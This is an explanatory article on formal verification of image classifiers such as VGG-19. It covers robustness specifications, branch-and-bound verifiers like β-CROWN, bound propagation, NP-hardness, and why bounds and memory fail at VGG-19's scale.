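# Formal verification of large image networks such as VGG-19: where it stops, and what estimated specifications can show

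## What verifying an image network means, and how large VGG-19 is

In formal verification of a neural network, a program proves mathematically that the network gives an acceptable output on every input in a stated set. Testing checks only the inputs it runs. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to work on avionics in the early 2000s, and the first automated method to 2010, when the networks being verified had a few dozen neurons. Interest grew after 2014, once researchers had shown that a minimal change to an image could change an accurate classifier's answer.

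Image classifiers have been a standard subject for verifiers ever since, and the larger ones are still very hard to verify. VGG-19, which two Oxford researchers published in 2014, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It has about 144 million parameters and nearly 15 million neurons.

### From a photograph to a specification

VGG-19, like any classifier, is a function. Its input is a photograph, given as one number for each pixel in each of three colour channels. Its output is 1,000 scores, one for each class in the ImageNet collection of labelled images, such as goldfish or great white shark. It predicts the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so verifiers can ignore it.

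An adversarial example is an image that is very close to a correctly classified one but that the network puts in a different class. Distance here usually means the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The images within distance ε of an image x form a box, because each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others. The literature calls this box a ball, and ε is the perturbation radius.

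A specification pairs a set of inputs with a condition that the network's output must meet on all of them. For local robustness the set is the ball around x. If c is the right class and F_k(x′) is the network's score for class k on the image x′, the specification that Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, call canonical comes to this:

for every x′ within ε of x, and every class k other than c, F_c(x′) − F_k(x′) > 0.

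On ImageNet that makes 999 inequalities, and each must hold over the whole ball. A single image in the ball that violates one of them is a counterexample and makes the specification false.

Testing every image in the ball is infeasible, even counting only ordinary digital images, whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. At a radius of 4/255, each value can take up to nine levels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the ball can hold as many as 9 to the power 150,528 images, a number with more than 143,000 digits.

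Leofante and colleagues write the general case as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. Whenever an input meets the precondition, the network's output must meet the postcondition. The ball is one possible precondition, and it is narrow, because a proof for one photograph of a goldfish covers only that photograph and its near copies. They call a property global if it covers the network's entire input domain, and local if it covers some region of it.

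### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification or to find an input that breaks it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance in this yearly competition as a network, a specification and a time limit. The verifier may report that the specification holds, report a violation, or fail to answer before time runs out. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores zero.

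The penalty reflects the importance of soundness. A sound verifier never reports a false specification as proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always printed "unknown" would be sound. A complete verifier would also settle every query, given enough time and memory. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" even when the specification is true, usually because its simplified description of the network's possible outputs includes some the network can never produce.

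Violations are much easier to check than proofs. Anyone can run the network once on a supposed counterexample and look at the scores, so when two tools disagree, the competition's organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. In 2026 they also required the submitted input to lie exactly inside the specified set, with no allowance for rounding. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the network runs in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the decision boundary can therefore pass or fail depending on numerical details.

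An experiment on VGG-19 shows the difference between complete and incomplete methods. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) tested images between a photograph of a bell pepper and an adversarial version of it. Each input set started part of the way along that path, such as at 98%, and extended by at most one ten-millionth of the full change. For the sets starting at 50%, 80%, 95% and 97%, both an exact (complete) method and an approximate (incomplete) one proved that VGG-19 still recognises a bell pepper. At 98%, the exact method took about 68 seconds to find a counterexample, an image that the network labels a strawberry. The approximate method took about as long and returned "unknown".

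Verifiers can therefore prove something about VGG-19, but the input set in this experiment is a short line segment, with only one number free to vary. An L∞ ball around the same photograph leaves 150,528 numbers free. Tran and colleagues concluded that every method they knew of, including their own, works on large networks only when the input set is small.

### Counting the neurons

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced a family of networks built to test whether depth improves accuracy. VGG stands for Visual Geometry Group, the Oxford group where they worked. VGG-19 is the deepest of the family, with 16 convolutional layers followed by 3 fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters, here 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. In a fully connected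 layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Each hidden neuron applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), to its weighted input z. It passes a positive input on unchanged (the neuron is "on") and replaces a negative one with zero (the neuron is "off").

The number of ReLUs in a convolutional layer is its width times its height times its number of filters. The convolutions preserve the width and height of the image, and each of the five max-pooling layers halves both by keeping only the largest value in every 2-by-2 square. The number of filters starts at 64 and doubles after each pooling layer until it reaches 512.

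| Stage | Size of each layer's output | Layers | ReLUs per layer | ReLUs in the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 224 × 224 × 64 | 2 | 3,211,264 | 6,422,528 |
| Convolutional 2 | 112 × 112 × 128 | 2 | 1,605,632 | 3,211,264 |
| Convolutional 3 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 4 | 802,816 | 3,211,264 |
| Convolutional 4 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 4 | 401,408 | 1,605,632 |
| Convolutional 5 | 14 × 14 × 512 | 4 | 100,352 | 401,408 |
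| All convolutional layers | | 16 | | 14,852,096 |
| Fully connected, hidden | 4,096 | 2 | 4,096 | 8,192 |

The third fully connected layer produces the 1,000 scores and has no ReLU, so it doesn't add to the count. VGG-19 has 14,860,288 ReLU neurons in total, and about one in 1,800 of them is in the fully connected layers. A verifier must also handle the pooling layers, which add about 1.5 million units that each output the largest of four numbers.

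Unlike the neurons, most of the parameters are in the fully connected layers. PyTorch's reference page for the pretrained *vgg19* gives a total of 143,667,240 parameters. About 86% of them are in the three fully connected layers, and the first of these, which joins 25,088 inputs to 4,096 neurons, has more than 100 million. Convolutional layers have few parameters because they reuse the same filters at every position. The first one has 1,792 parameters and 3.2 million neurons. The difficulty of a proof depends much more on how many neurons could be either on or off than on the number of parameters. In 2018 Leofante and colleagues described the best verifiers as able to handle, to some extent, networks with nodes "in the order of thousands".

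VGG-19 is long out of date as a classifier. The Oxford team came second in the classification track of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) measured its ImageNet accuracy at 72.2%, against 86.6% for the best convolutional network it tested. Verification researchers still use the VGG family because it is large and built from simple, standard parts. VGG-16, which has three fewer convolutional layers, was still among the VNN-COMP benchmarks in 2026, and verifiers have proved some specifications about it.

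### Why a proof may be missing

When a verifier runs out of time on VGG-19, the specification may be false, or it may be true with a proof that the verifier cannot find, and nobody may know which. These cases need different remedies, but "unknown" or "timeout" in a results table does not distinguish between them. A better verifier is needed if the specification is true. If it is false, a better verifier would only find the counterexample sooner, and the remedy is a smaller input set or a different network.

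For an ordinarily trained VGG-19 and the usual L∞ ball, most specifications are very probably false. The customary radius on ImageNet is 4/255. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* trains and compares its robust networks at that radius, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses it. Smaller balls already contain counterexamples. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports an attack by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error and moves it back into the ball whenever it leaves. On three random samples of 5,000 images, the attack reduced the accuracy of a VGG-family network from 70–72% to 0.7% or less at a radius of 0.01, which is about 2.6/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Any counterexample in this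 smaller ball is also a counterexample in the 4/255 ball.

Other experiments gave similar results. A PGD attack in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 73.36% to 0.35%, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack, a widely used benchmark attack, reduces the accuracy of nearly all networks without robust training to below 10%. For VGG-19, *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found adversarial examples for 94.3% of images while changing no pixel by more than 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. That limit is looser than the customary radius of 4/255, so the figure is weaker evidence about that radius. The paper also tested 2,000 random perturbations per image, drawn from a ball with ten times the radius of the successful attack. At most 2.5% of images were misclassified under any of them,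 so counterexamples can be close to an image and still so rare that random sampling almost never finds one.

However, *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* also assembled sets of images that resist attack unusually well, and on those the VGG network kept 54.1% accuracy at the same radius of 0.01. Surviving the attack doesn't prove that an image is robust at that radius, because a stronger attack might still find a counterexample. Only a counterexample or a proof can settle the question.

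A verifier can fail to prove a true specification, but we can usually identify such cases only after a stronger tool finds the proof. Tran and colleagues tested two sound but incomplete methods on the same 100 input sets for a network that classifies handwritten digits. In one setting, the older method proved 38 specifications and theirs proved 88, so there were at least 50 true specifications that the older method failed to prove. On a larger digit network, the older method ran out of memory on some of the sets.

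Geng and colleagues give a case where the specification is at fault. For one image of a handwritten 1, the nearest training image of the same digit was at an L∞ distance of 0.5294, while an adversarial example was at 0.2. Any L∞ ball around that image large enough to include another of the training 1s also includes the adversarial example, so no verifier could prove robustness on it.

They replaced the ball with an activation pattern, which describes a class by listing neurons that must be on and neurons that must be off. They estimated such patterns for five ImageNet classes on the 8,192 hidden neurons in the fully connected part of VGG-19, and reported that verifying specifications on a network of this size is "currently impossible". The attacks described above do not settle whether the patterns are correct, because an adversarial image inside the ball may not fit the pattern. The patterns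 may be true specifications that a better verifier could prove, or they may be false, with counterexamples that no attack has yet produced. The open question is how much anyone can learn about which is the case without a proof, and how far to rely on the patterns in the meantime.

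## How complete verifiers search for a proof

A ReLU network is a piecewise linear function. Once it is fixed which neurons are on and which are off, every score is a linear function of the pixel values, and checking a linear condition over a box takes one short calculation. But the number of pieces can be very large, because n ReLU neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off.

Most complete verifiers avoid listing these combinations by using branch and bound. They cover many combinations at once with an approximate calculation, and separate them only where the approximation is too coarse to decide. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe the usual loop. With a search for counterexamples added, it runs as follows:

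1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the input of every neuron, over the whole input set.
2. Replace each unstable neuron, meaning one that these bounds allow to be on or off, with a linear relaxation.
3. Use the relaxation to bound the network's output. If the bound meets the output condition, the case is proved.
4. If it does not, look for a counterexample. Finding one ends the search.
5. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron, make one case in which it is on and another in which it is off, and treat each case from step 1.

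The specification is true if every case is proved. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the search as a tree, with the original query at the root and one on/off decision at each fork. The search always ends, at least in exact arithmetic, because a case with no unstable neurons left is a linear problem.

### Bounds and relaxations

The interval rule bounds a neuron with the least computation. Suppose a neuron's input is z = w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ + b, where each aᵢ lies between known limits. The lower bound on z uses the lower limit of aᵢ where the weight wᵢ is positive and the upper limit where it is negative. The upper bound uses the opposite limits. If z lies in [l, u], the neuron's output lies in [max(0, l), max(0, u)], and these limits are then used to bound the next layer. In the first layer, for a ball of radius ε, z can differ from its value at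 the central image by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

Interval bounds are sound but loose because they treat the values entering a neuron as independent, although these values all come from the same image and often can't reach their extremes together.

If l is at least 0, the neuron is on throughout the set and its output equals z. If u is at most 0, it is off and its output is 0. When l is below 0 and u is above 0, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it. The output h must then satisfy three linear inequalities:

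h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). The triangle is sound because it includes every true pair of z and h, but it also includes pairs that the neuron never produces. The error is greatest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle includes values up to −ul/(u − l). Narrower bounds make the triangle smaller, so good bounds in the early layers help tighten the bounds in all the later ones.

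A linear programming solver can minimise or maximise the output subject to all these inequalities at once. This gives fairly tight bounds but is slow on large networks. Bound propagation is faster. One such method, CROWN, keeps the upper line and replaces the two lower inequalities with a single line h ≥ αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1. It then works backwards from the output, substituting one layer after another, until it has a linear bound in terms of the pixels. Every α in that range gives a sound bound, so a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts α by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

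### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons. Neuron A receives x₁ + x₂ and neuron B receives x₁ − x₂. The output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the claim is that y ≤ 2.5 for every input in the square.

The interval rule bounds the inputs of A and B to [−2, 2], so each neuron outputs at most 2 and y is at most 4, which isn't enough to prove the claim.

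With l = −2 and u = 2, the triangle's upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2,

which is at most 3. That is an improvement, because x₂ has cancelled, but it is still above 2.5. The relaxation reaches 3 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where the network's actual output is 2. The verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it splits neuron A.

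If A is off, y is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 2, and this proves that case. If A is on, it contributes exactly x₁ + x₂. Replacing B with its upper line then gives the bound 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which again reaches 3, this time at x₁ = x₂ = 1. So the verifier splits B within the case where A is on.

| Case | Expression that bounds y | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2 | 3 | undecided |
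| A off | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 2 | proved |
| A on, B relaxed | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3 | undecided |
| A on, B off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | proved |
| A on, B on | 2x₁ | 2 | proved |

The three proved cases cover the whole square, so the claim is true. Listing every combination would have taken four cases, but the search never had to split B when A was off. The true maximum of y is 2, which the network reaches whenever x₁ = 1. If the claim had been y ≤ 1.9, splitting could not have proved it, and running the network at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would have shown it to be false.

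On the same network, fast bound propagation can give a loose bound even after both neurons are split. Suppose the verifier is computing a lower bound on y in the case where both neurons are on and y = 2x₁. In this case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, which add up to 2x₁ ≥ 0, so y cannot be negative. Plain bound propagation cannot use these two conditions, so it returns −2, the minimum of 2x₁ over the whole square. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that splitting a neuron may therefore fail to tighten the bounds.

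Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, brings the conditions in through multipliers. For each neuron that a split has fixed as on, it subtracts β times the neuron's input, with β at least 0. Here it would bound

2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

Within the case, this expression never exceeds y, so its minimum over the square is a valid lower bound on y for any choice of multipliers. Setting both multipliers to 0 gives a bound of −2, while setting both to 1 cancels the x terms and raises the bound to 0. The multipliers also let the verifier discard combinations of on and off that no input can produce, because the lower bound for such a case grows without limit. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound is complete with β-CROWN. With plain CROWN, it is complete only if a slower solver checks for the impossible cases.

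### Choosing which neuron to split

A and B are interchangeable in the example, but in a large network the choice of neuron can determine whether the search finishes. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the output bound. Part of its score is the height of the triangle at z = 0, weighted by the neuron's effect on that bound. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes the few candidates that BaBSR scores highest, computes bounds for the resulting cases and keeps the most useful split. On one small image network, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced β-CROWN's average number of subproblems from about 510,000 to 208,000 and its average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

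*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats FSB as one instance of a general strategy, in which the verifier tries out splits before committing to one. The trials can also produce facts that the verifier reuses later. In two verifiers, the strategy solved up to 57% more instances. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) likewise treats scaling as dependent on which neuron the verifier splits. Along each path down the tree, subproblems change from undecided to proved at some depth. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) saves work by jumping ahead to find that depth instead of computing bounds at every step.

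### What NP-hardness implies

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is hard in the worst case. A counterexample here is an input that satisfies given linear conditions on the network's input and output. They showed that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into this question.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true/false variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. In the translation, each variable becomes a network input that is 0 or 1, and the negation of x is 1 − x. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

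1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up these values. With n clauses, the sum can reach n only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, so a program that could always decide whether the sum reaches n would also solve 3-SAT.

Networks accept fractions as inputs, so the proof must also force each input to be close to 0 or 1. The component that Katz and colleagues give for this doesn't work as printed. It requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε for a very small ε, but x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. With every input at 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every formula would count as satisfiable. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal 0 instead repairs the proof, because on the range from 0 to 1 this happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

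The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every query in time polynomial in the size of the network. A counterexample is always quick to check, but unless NP = coNP, some true specifications have no short proof in any proof system.

The theorem describes how the worst case grows, so it does not imply that a particular query, such as VGG-19 with one photograph and one radius, is hard, and it gives no running time for that query. The 2ⁿ figure comes from methods that split neurons into on and off cases, and the theorem does not establish that the time must grow that way. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives its worst case as 2^U subproblems, where U is the number of unstable neurons. Stable neurons add nothing to the exponent, so a huge network can be easy to verify when the input set is tiny. Components with more than two linear pieces raise the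 base. For example, a max-pooling unit over four values has four cases.

*Reluplex* shows that a verifier can need far fewer splits in practice than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues verified 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The program made 52,080 splits, or about 1,240 per network, to prove that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in a certain situation with another aircraft directly ahead. Splitting about 10% of the neurons often tightened the bounds enough to fix all the others. But the program ran out of time on a different property of a single network of the same size.

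The size of the input set mattered as much as the property. For one test point on the same network, proving local robustness took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1. Increasing the radius tenfold therefore made the proof take about 2,400 times as long.

### The main families of tools

Reluplex is a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines a search over true/false choices with a specialised procedure, here for linear arithmetic. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It extends the simplex method for linear programming to repair these violations one by one, and splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. Because many neurons never need a split, this "lazy" approach did much better than general-purpose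 solvers. On eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with four hours for each, two SMT solvers answered none, two others answered two each, and the optimisation program Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. But it used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. Several of them later built Marabou, which also uses branch and bound.

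Mixed-integer programming hands the on/off choices to a general solver such as Gurobi. For each unstable neuron, the encoding adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and the conditions

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ud, and h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces h = z, and setting d = 0 forces h = 0, so the encoding is exact. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the highest h that the last two conditions allow is u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the triangle's upper line. The solver therefore starts from the same relaxation and runs its own branch and bound on d. This approach is still useful on small networks, where α,β-CROWN, the verifier built around β-CROWN, uses it.

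Tools based on star sets, such as nnenum and NNV, push the whole input set through the network. A star set has a central point, a list of directions, and linear limits on how far to move along each. Linear layers, including convolutions, transform the centre and directions exactly. At an unstable ReLU, the exact method splits the set into one part where the ReLU is on and one where it is off, so the number of sets can double each time. The approximate method keeps one set and applies the triangle relaxation. Tran and colleagues used both methods on VGG-19 in the bell pepper experiment. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV now tries random inputs first, then increasingly precise approximations, and the exact method only when those fail. NNV also has a mode that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

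α,β-CROWN runs bound propagation on a graphics processor (GPU), which can treat a large batch of subproblems in parallel. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with earlier verifiers on 100 properties of a small network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a limit of one hour each. A method that used a linear programming solver examined about 1,020 subproblems per property on average, took 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36%. β-CROWN with FSB examined 208,000, took 118 seconds and timed out on 3%. It spent less than a thousandth as long on each subproblem, so it could afford a much larger tree. The older figures come from other papers, and the machines may have differed, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to hardware. The multipliers contributed as well: a GPU method that used CROWN without the split conditions timed out on 17% of the properties, against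 6% for β-CROWN with BaBSR.

NeuralSAT borrows clause learning from SAT solvers, the programs that decide logical formulas such as those in 3-SAT. When a combination of on/off choices is impossible or already proved safe, the solver identifies which choices led to that result and records a clause that rules out repeating them. For example, if "A off and B on" can't occur, the clause "A on or B off" keeps the solver from trying that pair anywhere else in the tree. Reluplex had already used a related technique to undo several splits at once when an early one caused a contradiction.

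These families now overlap a great deal. PyRAT and CORA propagate zonotopes, sets with a simpler form than star sets, and also split inputs or neurons on a GPU. Researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in 2026, using the AI coding tool Claude Code over two months. It combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, optimised slopes in the style of α-CROWN, and branch and bound on a GPU.

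### What recent additions save

The triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately. One way around this is to add a cutting plane, a linear inequality that every true state of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. In the worked example, the outputs of A and B add up to at most 1 + x₁, but the two triangles allow up to 2 + x₁. Adding the 1 + x₁ limit as a cutting plane would reduce the bound from 3 to 2 and prove the claim without a split.

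*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which uses cuts from a mixed-integer solver in bound propagation on a GPU. The paper lists as a limitation that a general solver does not use the structure of the verification problem. BICCOS, a later method, derives cuts from conflicts found during branch and bound. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) continues work on relaxing several neurons together and notes that tightening bounds after each split limits the growth of the search tree.

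Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, reduces the input set itself. Existing verifiers usually compute the bounds of hidden neurons once and keep them, because recomputing them after every split takes too much computation. But each split also restricts the inputs. Requiring a neuron to be off, for instance, excludes part of the box, and the method turns this into a linear condition on the inputs. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the box to the smallest one that still contains all the permitted points, then updates the stored bounds with little computation. "Complete clipping" applies the conditions directly to the bounds of selected neurons, which is more precise but takes longer.

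Zhou and colleagues illustrate this on a network with two inputs, x₁ from −1 to 2 and x₂ from −2 to 1. The first neuron's input is x₁ − 7x₂ + 6, and the second's is 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, which can be as high as 5. If the first neuron is off, x₁ can be at most 1 and x₂ must be at least 5/7. In that smaller box the second neuron's input is always negative, so it is off too and needs no split.

Clipping gives the largest reductions on problems with few inputs, where verifiers split the input box instead of the neurons. On a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The reduction was 79% for ACAS Xu and 52% for a set of networks used in computer systems, but the time for the computer-systems networks rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds because each subproblem took longer. On a much harder task, a controller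 for a quadrotor drone, α,β-CROWN gave no answer in three days without clipping. With complete clipping, it finished in about 22 hours, after 1.1 billion subproblems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a more modest estimate by the α,β-CROWN team, that clipping reduces problem size and time on controller-stability tasks by over 50%.

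For image networks, verifiers split on neurons, because halving the range of one pixel among thousands would gain little. The averages below cover only the instances each method verified, so a method that proves harder instances can have a higher average.

| Benchmark | Method | Instances verified | Average subproblems | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | β-CROWN | 59.5% | 1,536 | 8.2 |
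| | BICCOS cuts | 60.5% | 770 | 8.8 |
| | BICCOS cuts and clipping | 65.5% | 122 | 8.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | β-CROWN | 67.5% | 831 | 8.7 |
| | BICCOS cuts | 69.0% | 498 | 9.7 |
| | BICCOS cuts and clipping | 72.0% | 118 | 10.5 |

Cuts and clipping together reduced the average number of subproblems by 92% on CIFAR-100 and 86% on Tiny ImageNet, even though they also proved more instances. The comparison is cleaner on a small CIFAR-10 network, where β-CROWN verified 45.5% of the images with or without clipping. Clipping alone reduced the average number of subproblems there from 12,621 to 1,037, and the time from 5.3 to 1.4 seconds.

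On the two larger benchmarks, the verifier proved more instances within the time limit, but its average time hardly changed. These networks have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, far fewer than VGG-19. Even with both additions, the verifier proved 65.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances, while no verifier could prove more than 84.0%.

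## Why bounds and memory fail at the size of VGG-19

When a verifier runs on VGG-19, the bounds get looser from layer to layer, which leaves more neurons to split. Computing the bounds can take more memory than a GPU has, and the pooling layers add more cases. Size makes all of these problems worse, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Verifiers have proved robustness for a network of nearly a million neurons in milliseconds, and have run out of time on networks with 200 neurons.

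### How bounds loosen with depth

Suppose that the values entering a layer lie between l and u. As Baader, Müller and colleagues show in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), the interval rule then places each neuron's input within

|W|(u − l)/2

of its value at the midpoint, where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. If all the incoming intervals are equally wide, a neuron's interval is wider than they are by a factor equal to the sum of its absolute weights, known as the absolute row sum.

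The true range usually grows much less than the interval bounds, because positive and negative weights partly cancel. For example, applying a layer that turns x₁ and x₂ into (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 twice gives back x₁ and x₂. But the layer's absolute row sums are √2, so two rounds of the interval rule double every width. If x₁ and x₂ start in [−1, 1], then after 18 such layers, the number of hidden layers in VGG-19, x₁ still lies in [−1, 1], but its interval bounds are [−512, 512]. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that interval bounds grow exponentially for orthogonal layers, which, like this one, preserve all distances.

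In seven of VGG-19's convolutional layers, each neuron has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 inputs. If the weights were random, with the scaling common at the start of training (variance 2/n for n inputs), the absolute values of a neuron's weights would add up to about 2√(n/π), or 77. Even if the ReLU cut off half of every interval, interval widths would grow about 38-fold per layer. Trained weights aren't random, so this is only a rough guide. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) studies the same effect through tightness, the true width divided by the interval width. In untrained networks, tightness falls with the square root of the number of neurons per layer and exponentially with depth. For two linear layers with 500 neurons between them, it is about 0.056.

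CROWN keeps this cancellation between linear layers, but it uses bounds on each hidden neuron to relax that neuron, and if those bounds are loose, so is the result. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) compared their verifier GPUPoly, which computes CROWN-style bounds for all layers, with a faster one that uses intervals for the hidden neurons. On three ordinarily trained networks with up to 88,000 neurons, GPUPoly proved 20,695 of 25,352 specifications, and the faster verifier proved none.

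Using interval bounds within CROWN can change its output bounds far more in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split CROWN between two GPUs and used interval bounds for some hidden neurons to reduce communication. They tested digit classifiers with layers of 256 neurons. The shallowest network needed no interval bounds, and its output bounds matched ordinary CROWN's to within rounding error. The lower bounds differed from ordinary CROWN's by up to 5.64 on the next deeper network and by up to 792 on the deepest.

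### The relaxation barrier

Better bounds on the hidden neurons help only up to a limit. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no method that relaxes each activation function separately, CROWN included, can beat a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation at every neuron, with the tightest bounds that the relaxation allows. They computed this optimum by solving linear programs for every hidden neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

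The result was only slightly better than a fast method's. For digit classifiers trained normally or on adversarial examples, the radius provable with the optimum was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the one at which a PGD attack succeeded. For CIFAR-10 networks, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. These figures come from ten images per dataset, and a stronger attack might succeed at a smaller radius, which would narrow the gap.

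A comparison with an exact mixed-integer solver removes that doubt. On a digit network with 200 hidden neurons, trained on adversarial examples and tested at a radius of 0.1, the exact solver proved robustness for 65.6% of the test images, while the best possible relaxation proved it for 38.4%. So at least 27% of the images were robust, but no method limited to separate relaxations could have proved them robust without splitting.

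Baader and colleagues later proved that this problem arises even for a function as simple as max(x, y). No finite ReLU network can compute it so that the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on every box. The usual construction is y + ReLU(x − y). With x and y between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle's upper line gives (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. The exact range is easy to find by other means. Since max(x, y) never decreases when x or y increases, it is enough to evaluate the function at the box's lowest and highest corners.

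Verifiers can get past the 2019 barrier by relaxing more than one quantity at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each neuron over all its separate inputs instead of their weighted sum, and a fast algorithm based on this relaxation beats the strongest method that the barrier allows. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that even an optimal relaxation of all the neurons in each layer together is incomplete for general ReLU networks. A complete verifier that uses such a relaxation therefore still has to split, though it needs fewer splits than one that relaxes neurons one by one.

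### From unstable neurons to timeouts

If we assume, for illustration, that 0.1% of VGG-19's ReLUs are unstable, a verifier may have to split about 14,860 neurons. The number of on/off combinations is 2 to the power 14,860, which has 4,474 digits.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the worst-case computation for complete verification as this kind of exponential multiplied by the computation for one relaxation, which grows with the number of weights. One relaxation is also a large computation for VGG-19. Running the network once on one image takes about 19.6 billion multiplications. Carrying a linear bound back from the output takes about as many for each class margin, so 999 margins take about 20 trillion. The paper also argues against the common claim that tight relaxations solve the scaling problem, because the added constraints make each subproblem slower to solve.

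In practice, searches visit a tiny fraction of the combinations. Many unstable neurons have little effect on the margin, so the verifier can leave them relaxed. Fixing one neuron often stabilises others, as it did in the ACAS Xu proofs. A single proof can also close a branch containing a huge number of combinations.

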